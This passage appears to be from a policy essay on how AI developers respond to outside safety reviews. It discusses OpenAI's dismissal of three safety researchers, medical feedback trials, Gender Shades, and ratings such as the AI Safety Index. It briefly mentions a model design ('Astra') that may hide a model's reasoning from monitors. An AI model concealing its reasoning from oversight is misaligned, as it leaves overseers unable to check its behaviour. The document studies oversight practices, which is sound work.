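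In the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the article about Astra. They wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that people cannot monitor. They also warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for firing.

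Each of the three gave a different account of the reason:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. His answer was that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the inquiry and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She said that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
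- Balesni said that he was dismissed for "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", although this may be his own summary of what he heard. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from what he shared, and he coordinated the work with board members and senior executives.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group (cited in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

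The letter ended by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let safety staff work openly with outside groups, and to set clear rules on how staff may do so. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers and said that OpenAI agreed with their recommendations. Publishing those rules would be an easy way for the company to show that it meant this.

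OpenAI has not disclosed which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. It did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies, the circumstances of the dismissals or how it protects employees who raise concerns. Bot Mutiny had found no outside review of either side's account by 11 October. Later that month Casar's group sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November. The group asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, among other things.

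Outsiders cannot decide who is right without the evidence, but the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An employee whose job is to talk to a reviewer can still break a confidentiality rule while doing it. It could therefore be true both that OpenAI dismissed Korbak over his contact with METR and that it did not punish anyone for raising concerns. Public advocacy alone does not easily explain the dismissals, since, according to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that popularised a term Wang had coined.

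Even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly with outside reviewers, who depend on staff to explain what documents leave out. An employee who knows that Korbak lost his job over his communication with METR, but not what he did wrong, may decide it is safest to say as little as possible. Nobody has measured whether this has happened. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with outside evaluators. It has not done so thus far, and it announced its embedded pilots the following month, though Apollo has complained about its access.

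OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, also relays Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sending the board a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage. In both disputes the company cited the handling of information and the former employees cited their safety work, but the public could not see the evidence.

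### Judging the reasons

Developers have good security reasons to keep some information secret. If a reviewer finds a prompt that gets a model to help with biological weapons, publishing it before the company fixes the fault would help attackers. OpenAI also has reason to worry about spying. The Free Press Journal mentions the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

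Security justifies withholding only particular details from people who might misuse them, and only while those details are dangerous. A developer with a real security concern can still show the details to a vetted reviewer and tell the public whether it has fixed the problem. The concern looks like a pretext if the developer withholds the whole finding, or keeps withholding it after the danger has passed.

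Trade secrets are harder to judge, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety problem. Rivals would like to copy Astra's design if it improves performance, but reviewers need to know if it also hides the model's reasoning. OpenAI could keep the design secret and still report how much harder it makes the model to monitor. A company that refuses to publish even the result of such a test is protecting itself from criticism more than from imitation. The Seoul commitments similarly allow companies to keep sensitive commercial information from the public, but still expect them to share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments. Readers can also check whether the developer is equally secretive about good results, since companies usually publish a model's best scores on the day they release it.

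A company may also fear that a written finding will later be used in court as evidence that it knew about a danger. This fear is reasonable and can explain why a spokesperson says very little, but it does not explain leaving the fault in place, since doing nothing after a warning puts a company in a worse legal position than acting on it. American federal courts also generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, so developers there have less reason to fear that fixing a fault will be treated as an admission.

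Employment and privacy law may limit what OpenAI can publish about the researchers it dismissed, but the company could still let an independent investigator examine the evidence and publish a conclusion. The researchers have already discussed their cases in public, which weakens any argument that silence protects them.

Developers complain that their competitors disclose less, and they are often right. In April 2025, while critics were pressing Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without any safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. A developer that publishes more gives its critics more to criticize, and may look worse than a rival that publishes nothing. That is a reason for raters to give lower scores to developers that publish nothing, and for governments to require the same disclosures from everyone, but it is a weak reason to withhold a document that already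 exists and takes little effort to publish.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks really have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions let outsiders partly check the claim that competition justifies weaker safeguards. A developer that blames unnamed competitors and accepts no such conditions is asking for an unlimited exemption. Its case is weaker still if it opposes rules that would bind those competitors too, unless it can show what is wrong with the rules.

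Reviewers make mistakes, and a developer that finds one can usually name the faulty question or scoring rule, show how the result changes without it, and give the reviewer the data to repeat the calculation. A general complaint about "methodology" provides none of this evidence. Even a real error doesn't refute the reviewer's other findings. A developer that says the reviewer lacked context should supply that context, and the complaint is less convincing if the developer had restricted the reviewer's access.

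The timing of a developer's objection to a test method helps show whether the objection is real or just convenient. A developer that accepted a test while its models did well and rejected it after a bad result needs to explain what changed. It may have a sound explanation, such as that the test no longer suits newer models. Reviewers can reduce the doubt by asking the developer to record its objections to the method before either side has seen the results.

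## How the wording of a criticism changes its reception

A reviewer who finds a fault can call the team careless or name the test it should rerun, and can add a target, a deadline or an assurance of good will. Medicine has the largest body of trials on whether such choices matter. The trials study "audit and feedback", which means measuring how often clinicians follow a recommended practice, such as testing diabetic patients on time, and showing them how the result compares with a standard. Researchers decide at random who gets the feedback.

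### How much feedback changes medical practice

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 140 randomised trials of audit and feedback in 2012. Clinicians followed the desired practice a median of 4.3 percentage points more often, according to Ivers, Sales and colleagues (2014) in *No more 'business as usual' with audit and feedback interventions*. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.5 to 16 points. About a quarter of the interventions had no effect or made practice worse.

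The median gain is smaller in the current update, Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026), which includes 292 trials from searches up to June 2020. It is now 2.7 points, with an interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6. If clinicians gave the right treatment to 60 patients in 100 without feedback, they would give it to about 63 with feedback. An average weighted toward larger studies is higher, at 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Most of the trials combined feedback with something else, usually teaching, so feedback may not account for the whole gain.

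A doctor may make the same prescribing decision hundreds of times a year, while a developer publishes only a few risk reports, in which it argues, with evidence, how dangerous its models are. These percentages therefore can't serve as a forecast for AI companies. The trials are more useful for comparing different kinds of feedback.

### Features that go with larger effects

The 2012 review found that feedback had larger effects when clinicians were performing poorly to begin with and when it came from a supervisor or senior colleague. Effects were also larger when clinicians received feedback more than once, when they received it both in speech and in writing, and when it included an explicit target and an action plan.

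In *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?*, Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues (2014) analysed 98 comparisons from 62 of the trials. They used meta-regression, a statistical method for finding trial features associated with larger or smaller results.

| Feature of the feedback | Estimated gain (points) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor or respected colleague | 25.2 | 10 |
| From the researchers | 15.2 | 52 |
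| From a standards body or employer's representative | 9.2 | 3 |
| Once only | 7.5 | 52 |
| Less than monthly | 14.0 | 26 |
| Up to monthly | 18.5 | 10 |
| Up to weekly | 27.6 | 5 |
| Target without an action plan | 10.9 | 5 |
| Action plan without a target | 17.2 | 32 |
| Both | 23.2 | 4 |
| Neither | 18.2 | 57 |

The estimates are far above the median gain of 4.4 points in the same trials, so only the differences between rows are informative. Even those differences can be based on little data, since only four comparisons combined a target with a plan and only three involved a standards body or employer. Feedback with a target but no plan did worse than feedback with neither, perhaps because people learn that they fall short but not what to do about it. Feedback given in both speech and writing did no better than written feedback alone.

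Comparisons between trials are also weaker evidence than comparisons within them. Each trial randomly assigns which clinicians get feedback, but nobody randomly assigned which trials would use weekly feedback or a respected sender. Suppose researchers mostly sent weekly feedback about simple tasks, such as filling in a chart, and one-off feedback about difficult ones, such as managing diabetes. Weekly feedback would then appear to work better even if frequency made no difference. A pattern across trials may not hold within any of them, and statisticians call the assumption that it does the ecological fallacy.

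The evidence on repetition shows that these patterns can be unreliable. In the 2014 analysis, the estimated gain rose steadily as feedback became more frequent. Cochrane's update, which included many more trials, instead linked repeated feedback to smaller effects, which its reviewers had not expected. The update again linked larger effects to low starting performance and action plans. Effects were also larger when feedback was interactive rather than purely written, and when it involved a local colleague the clinicians already knew.

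Rösler and colleagues cite research in which people were less hostile to an outsider's criticism when members of their own group embraced it. An outside reviewer might therefore ask a respected engineer at the company who agrees with a finding to present it. This might help overcome the intergroup sensitivity effect, which is people's tendency to resist criticism more when it comes from outsiders.

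### Tests of goals and action plans

Head-to-head trials randomly assign people to different versions of the feedback, which avoids the problem of comparing one trial with another. *Feedback GAP* (Ivers, Tu and colleagues, 2013) used this design to test whether a planning worksheet helps. The researchers sent 53 family doctors at 14 clinics in Ontario, Canada, a report every six months for two years. Each report showed how many of the doctor's patients with diabetes or heart disease met quality targets, and compared this with the results of the top tenth of participating doctors. Doctors at seven clinics also received a one-page worksheet for setting goals and writing "if–then" plans, which specify an action and the situation that should trigger it.

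The worksheet made no difference to the main outcomes. Average systolic blood pressure was 128 in both groups, and cholesterol was almost the same. Patients in the worksheet group scored 72% for receiving recommended tests and prescriptions, compared with 70% in the other group, a gap small enough to be chance. Blood sugar control was slightly better with the worksheet, but this was one of many secondary measures.

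Only 10 of the 22 doctors who received the worksheet filled it in, and five of them did so just once. About half of their goals described a result they wanted instead of something they would do. Many practices had nobody responsible for searching the records for patients who needed attention, and doctors doubted that the more aggressive targets would benefit patients. The trial shows that sending busy people a planning form achieves little, but it doesn't show whether a good plan would help. A reviewer who attaches a blank template to a list of findings should expect a similar response.

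In *Impact of audit and feedback with action implementation toolbox* (2019), Roos-Blom, Gude and colleagues gave 21 Dutch intensive care units online feedback about how well staff managed patients' pain. All the units received an action plan template, in which they assigned each action to particular people and set a deadline. For ten of the units, the researchers had already filled the template with likely obstacles and suggested actions, some with supporting materials.

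Over six months, the share of shifts with adequate pain management rose by 14.8 percentage points in the units that received suggestions and by 4.8 points in the others. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The units that received suggestions started lower, at 59.8% against 69.3%, and both groups finished at about 74%. Low performers tend to gain more from feedback, so the suggestions may have had a smaller effect than the raw difference. Roos-Blom and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it mattered much, because both groups still had plenty of room to improve.

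Staff in both groups measured pain more often, but patients' pain scores did not clearly improve in either group. A developer could likewise run more tests after a criticism without making its models safer.

Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues examined the units' plans in *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions* (2019). In units that received no suggestions from the researchers, about a third of the planned actions involved checking the data or exploring possible solutions, compared with about a sixth in units that received them. Units with suggestions typically planned eight changes to their practice and completed four, while the others planned five and completed three. The difference in completed changes could be due to chance. Staff in both groups complained of costs, scarce resources and competing priorities. No unit took up the suggestion to give nurses more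 freedom to prescribe pain medication.

Developers also tend to question a reviewer's data first. If a reviewer proposes a workable first step, the company may move on to repairs sooner. But the proposal will not free up an engineer or postpone a release, and the company may choose the easiest items on the list, as the intensive care units did.

Feedback to whole institutions may be harder to act on. In *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services*, institutions received their own results alongside benchmarks but did not improve significantly on the measures where they had the most room to improve. Earlier studies it cites found that recipients sometimes considered a low score good enough, thought the measure unimportant, or lacked support from their organisation.

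### Saying that the criticism is meant to help

Outsiders can also try to reduce suspicion by explaining why they are criticising. Rösler and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 44 and 34 Dutch participants, who repeatedly divided an imaginary €20 between themselves and a charity. After a selfish choice, they saw a one-word judgement of their character, such as "uncooperative", supposedly from a stranger whose attitude to sharing was similar to or different from their own. Some strangers said they wanted to help by reminding participants of their own statement that giving was important. Others claimed to be better people than the participant, or gave no reason. Participants rated the fairness of each judgement from 1 to 7.

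Participants rated judgements from strangers who wanted to help 0.25 points higher than judgements from those who claimed superiority in the first experiment, and 0.10 points higher in the second. In the second experiment, they also rated judgements from strangers who wanted to help 0.09 points higher than judgements from those who gave no reason. Average ratings stayed near 2, so participants still thought the criticism unfair.

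Explaining the motive had a clearer effect on what people thought of the critic. In the first experiment, participants rated outsiders' intentions 0.74 points lower than insiders' when the critics gave no reason for their criticism. When outsiders gave reasons, the gap shrank to 0.13 points, which could be chance. A reviewer loses nothing by saying that a report is meant to help. However, the participants knew almost nothing about the outsiders, whereas a developer can look at a reviewer's funding and past reports.

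Rösler and colleagues also mention research in which outsiders met less hostility when they admitted to having the fault they were criticizing. A reviewer could do this honestly by describing the weaknesses of its own tests, which readers need to know about anyway.

### Rewriting a criticism of a risk report

Suppose someone reads Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) and complains that "Anthropic isn't being candid about how much AI is speeding up its research." The company could reply that the report runs to more than 80 pages and has a section on redactions and transparency. Neither the complaint nor the reply contains much that a reader could check.

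In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

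A reviewer could use these facts to rewrite the complaint. The version below is an illustration, not a recommendation that METR made.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | The public report puts the speed-up below a factor of 2. The private report treats a factor above 2 as plausible. Readers of the public report cannot tell how close the estimate is. |
| Seriousness | High, because readers may think that AI is speeding up research much less than the company believes. |
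| Target | The public report gives the central estimate and says whether the plausible range includes 2. |
| Suggested action | Replace "not yet by a factor of 2" with "by a factor of roughly 2, and possibly more". |
| Owner | The executive who approves the risk report |
| Date | 15 January 2027 |
| Check | Someone who has read both versions confirms that they agree. |

The original complaint was about the company's honesty, while the new one is about a sentence that an employee can correct in an afternoon. Kluger and DeNisi's theory suggests that this change should help, because it draws attention to the task and away from the self. Anthropic could still refuse, but it would have to explain what was wrong with the finding or the proposed change. Confidentiality would be a weak reason to refuse, because the 1.97 figure is already public.

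The suggested action has the best support from trials. The intensive care study supports it, although its groups had unequal starting points, and Cochrane reports that head-to-head trials support feedback designed to help people identify and act on the most important items. The evidence for a target is weaker, and a target alone may not help. Neither Feedback GAP nor the intensive care study tested naming an owner and a date. These details are still worth including, because without them it is hard to tell later whether a developer has done what it agreed to do.

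Medical auditors in the UK have shown that reviewers can adopt this format widely. In *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, Khan, Alderson and colleagues (2020) looked for action plans that specified who should do what, when and where. They found them in 9 of 23 national audit reports in 2015 and in all 14 checked in 2019. The share of reports that linked recommendations to a standard rose from 26% to 93%. The study did not examine whether hospitals then gave better care.

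All the 2019 reports used data at least six months old, which makes it easier for hospitals to dismiss the results as outdated. This problem may be worse in AI. METR's review of the research section in Anthropic's August report concerned the models of 15 July and appeared on 5 November, almost four months later, and a company can release a new model in less time than that.

A criticism can be brief and still specific. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz pointed out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's risk report but had not. He recommended that it do so next time, which made clear who should act, what they should do and when.

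Criticism of an argument can also be precise. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, METR objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully. Anthropic can respond by adding the missing case or explaining why it doesn't matter. Developers can help reviewers by numbering their claims, as Anthropic did in the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. A reviewer who doubts that Anthropic has considered enough ways for things to go wrong can then dispute Claim 7, where the company calls its threat modelling sufficient.

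### When mild wording hides a serious finding

Courteous, practical wording can make a serious problem sound minor. If Anthropic took the action suggested in the example, readers would be better informed, but AI would still speed up the company's research just as much. Reviewers who report only what someone can check by a given date may also leave out their most important concerns, such as signs that managers discourage dissent.

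Readers can also miss the serious half of a balanced verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said in the same sentence that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company or journalist could quote only the first half.

METR used the word "plausible" because stronger wording would have overstated what it knew, not just to be polite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

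The trials give reviewers no good reason to understate a danger. The features supported by the trials make feedback easier to act on, not milder. Ivers, Sales and colleagues listed whether messages should be positive or negative, and whether feedback should start with something positive, as questions for future research. A reviewer can avoid insulting the staff and still say plainly that a safeguard could fail and people could die.

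Reviewers can guard against softening by rating the seriousness of every finding on a fixed scale before the developer sees the draft, and by putting the rating first. METR did something similar when it marked six of its gpt-oss recommendations as highly urgent. Reviewers can also say what danger would remain after the developer took the suggested step. The report should also include concerns that nobody can yet turn into a checkable request, and explain what evidence is missing.

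Readers need to know whether the developer influenced a criticism's wording. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers part of the company's August report. The reviewers disclosed this and said that they had made minor changes after hearing from the company but had not altered any conclusions. Publishing the original wording of each changed passage, where confidentiality allows, would let readers judge whether the changes were minor.

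## Private reports, public ratings and named comparisons

Once reviewers have worded a criticism, they have to choose who will read it. They can send it only to the developer, publish it, or publish a comparison that names several companies.

In a private report, a reviewer can include details that would help attackers or competitors if published. Staff can admit a problem without it appearing in the news, and managers can change their minds without public embarrassment. But they can also do nothing about the report without anyone outside the company knowing.

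Publishing a criticism makes it harder for the company to ignore, because customers, job applicants and lawmakers can ask what it did about the problem. But publication also gives the company a reason to defend itself, since a public admission may reduce sales or come up in court. Press officers and lawyers then respond to the reviewer, when engineers might otherwise have done so.

A comparison that names companies also makes them compete. A company can't easily say that a problem is unavoidable if a rival did better on the same test. The company may still look for a more flattering comparison, as the business schools did after the *Business Week* rankings.

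### Gender Shades

Reviewers can also use these channels one after another. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this with Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In 2017 they tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on portraits of members of parliament with a wide range of skin tones. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

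The researchers sent their paper to the companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and published the names the following February. Security researchers disclose software flaws in a similar way, using the publication date as a deadline. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the paper was sent, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. In the table, the gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, in percentage points.

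| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

The results show that companies could fix much of the problem within months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably influenced them.

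The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested their software in 2017, so it may have improved just as quickly from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru also had not chosen companies at random. With only three companies in one group and two in the other, one company's product schedule could change the result. Kairos had discussed the first audit in public, so it may have responded without being a target. If so, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

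The comparison also can't separate the effect of publicity from that of the private warning, because the three named companies received both. For about seven weeks of IBM's 66 days, only the private warning had gone out.

A better result on one test may not carry over to other uses. The researchers had not given the companies the test photographs, but had published enough information for anyone to rebuild the set and tune software to it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers to which its software assigned more than 99% confidence, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 16.97%.

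Amazon disputed the follow-up as soon as it appeared in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a manager in Amazon's cloud computing division, called the research misleading. He objected that the researchers had used software that Amazon had since improved, and that they had not disclosed their confidence threshold. He also said they had tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as gender, but drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant differences in gender classification across six ethnic groups.

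*Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology think tank ITIF, made the same distinction between analysis and recognition. The distinction is fair, because police cannot tell from an error rate for guessing gender how often the software will pick out the wrong suspect. But Amazon sold both features, and the researchers had measured one of them. Amazon's November improvements could not refute a result from August. Wood gave no error rates for his company's test, so outsiders could not compare it with the researchers' test.

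That April, a group of AI researchers published an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling the software to police. They called Amazon's response to the research "disappointing", according to Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition*. Biometric Update reported that the signatories included Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division. Amazon paused police use of its software only in June 2020, during nationwide protests for racial equality. The named companies had corrected error rates much sooner, but they could do so and keep selling the product, while the letter asked Amazon to give up customers.

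### Environmental ratings

Environmental ratings cover enough companies for a better comparison. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred firms rated by KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. Because KLD had expanded its coverage, they could track firms' environmental performance before and after a first rating and compare it with other firms' performance over the same period. The firms had not asked to be rated, so they were less likely to have already decided to improve.

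Firms that received poor initial ratings later improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply. This makes sense because a bad reputation does more harm if it could attract inspectors, and a firm that lags behind its peers may only need to copy them.

KLD did not assign poor ratings at random, so some of these firms might have improved anyway. For example, a firm that had an unusually bad year will probably do better in the next one. But this is less convincing as an explanation of why the improvement was concentrated in regulated industries.

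Good ratings may lead firms to do less. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which favourably rated firms then performed worse on social responsibility. Managers may have relaxed, or worried that shareholders would take a good rating as a sign of wasteful spending.

If AI developers behave like the firms in Chatterji and Toffel's study, low-rated companies should carry out cheap recommendations first and respond most strongly where they expect regulators to act.

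### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Researchers began scoring AI developers publicly in 2023. That autumn, the UK government listed 42 good safety practices and asked six companies to publish their policies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the policies within days, hoping to encourage a "race to the top". Anthropic came first with 82%, and Meta last with 48%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost points because they had not yet published policies on managing the risks of more capable models. Both companies had published such policies by the end of 2024, but they were already working on them when the scores came out, so the scores may have made no difference.

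The Future of Life Institute has since published four editions of its index. The table shows the overall scores of the six companies that appear in all four. A score of 4.0 is an A, and 1.0 is a D.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
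| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of the six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average rose for a year and then slipped. Small changes mean little, because the institute changed its indicators and some of its reviewers between editions. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37. Letter grades can also make a tiny change look important. For example, OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 in the latest edition, which gives the company a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text.

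More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only xAI and Zhipu gave substantial answers for the first edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute lowered the transparency grade of companies that did not engage. Three of seven companies, including OpenAI, answered for the second edition, five of eight for the third, and five of nine for the fourth, when Meta took part but xAI dropped out. The institute had also cut the survey from 85 questions to about 35, which probably made companies more willing to answer.

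Companies have been slower to act on the Future of Life Institute's recommendations. In July 2025, the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had done. A year later, only Anthropic had done so, though Google DeepMind and Meta had disclosed some details of theirs. Another possible reason for Anthropic's decision is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and includes protections for whistleblowers at AI companies.

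The December 2025 edition credited Meta and xAI with publishing safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. But both had already promised to do this at the Seoul summit, months before the first edition. Z.ai had made the same promise but had still not published a framework by July 2026, although the institute reminded it in July 2025 and asked again in both later editions. The institute also asked DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, three times, and it had not published one either.

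Other repeated requests would cost more or restrict what companies can do. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to define measurable danger thresholds in December 2025 and again the following July. In the first edition, reviewers called for outside checks of companies' risk assessments, and in the fourth they found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. The best grade for planning how to control far more capable AI was a D+ in both editions.

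Companies have also backslid somewhat. In July 2025, reviewers praised Anthropic for a trial with human participants that measured how much its model could help someone carry out a biological attack. The Future of Life Institute reported that, by July 2026, no company had run such a trial for the flagship model the institute assessed.

This pattern fits the environmental research fairly well, since companies have mostly made the cheaper changes. But laws, the Seoul promises and competition could explain much of the progress, and there is no similar group of unrated developers to compare them with.

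### Scoring the safety frameworks

A more detailed comparison can show a company exactly what a rival has already promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement.

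Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median.

This ceiling can exceed every real score. Suppose two companies are rated on two equally important criteria. One scores 80% for its thresholds and 0% for its audits, and the other scores 20% and 60%. Each averages 40%, but a company that matched the higher score on each criterion would average 70%.

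The gap was widest for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while most companies scored zero. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. It is harder for a company to call such arrangements impractical when a competitor has committed to them.

However, the 54% figure doesn't prove that one company could do everything at once. Each developer may have made the promises that were easiest for it, and the burdens of keeping them all would add up. Copying would also leave large gaps, because all twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate.

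The percentages depend heavily on the standard used. Anthropic scored 82% against the British government's list in 2023 and 34% against SaferAI's criteria two years later, but this does not mean its policies got worse. Its place at the top is more consistent across raters, although they are not fully independent, since the Future of Life Institute has used SaferAI's work in its own index.

### Objections to ratings

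A company might try to raise its score by adding well-written paragraphs to its framework and changing nothing else, which would be symbolic adoption. This could work because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a framework may not reflect what a company does.

They argue that documents are still worth rating because clear commitments give outsiders something to check. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the threat of fines gives company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" at the points where a company would have to decide whether to pause.

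The Future of Life Institute tries to limit this problem by looking at companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Some of the institute's other indicators are easier to satisfy on paper. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. A company could reasonably object that the endorsement indicator measures agreement with the institute's politics.

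The worst performers may not care about their ratings. In *Board reform versus profits*, a study of corporate governance ratings, Rowley, Shipilov and Greve argue that companies put public ratings below their established profit goals. This could describe xAI, which answered the first three surveys, then stopped, and now scores lower than when it started. Meta started lower still, with an F, but its score has risen in every edition since, so a low grade doesn't guarantee indifference or improvement. Chatterji and Toffel's results suggest that regulation could give indifferent companies more reason to act.

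Stelling and colleagues point out that regulators can also use ratings to find gaps in the law, investors to judge their exposure to risk, and business customers to choose a supplier. A rating that xAI ignores could still affect the company through any of these groups, though there is little evidence yet that this has happened.

Outside raters also lack inside knowledge, and environmental raters had a similar problem. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel checked the environmental ratings of KLD, a rating agency, against pollution and compliance records. KLD's "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, and firms with more of them had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. Its "strengths" did not predict pollution or violations. The same pattern seems plausible in AI, because incidents leave public evidence while good practices often appear only in a company's own account.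 If it holds, readers should trust a rater's criticism more than its praise.

Developers might question the reviewers' impartiality too. The index panel includes Sneha Revanur, the president of Encode, which campaigned for SB 53 and received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any one reviewer changed the result. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues were more open, publishing a spreadsheet that let readers replace the scores with their own.

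The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it can't verify what companies report. To address this, it publishes its evidence and surveys companies so they can fill in what is missing. Google DeepMind did not answer the survey for the July 2025 edition, and its spokesperson complained that month that ratings left out some of its safety work. The company answered the next survey, and its score rose from 1.76 to 2.08, although the rise may reflect better disclosure more than safer practice.

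## When a criticism arrives: release decisions, deadlines and incidents

A developer may respond differently to the same criticism depending on when it arrives. It can change its plans more easily before it has made a decision, such as setting a release date, than afterwards, when it would have to reverse itself. It may act sooner if it knows a reviewer will publish on a certain day. Managers who set a warning aside while things were going well may reconsider it after an accident.

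### Before or after the decision

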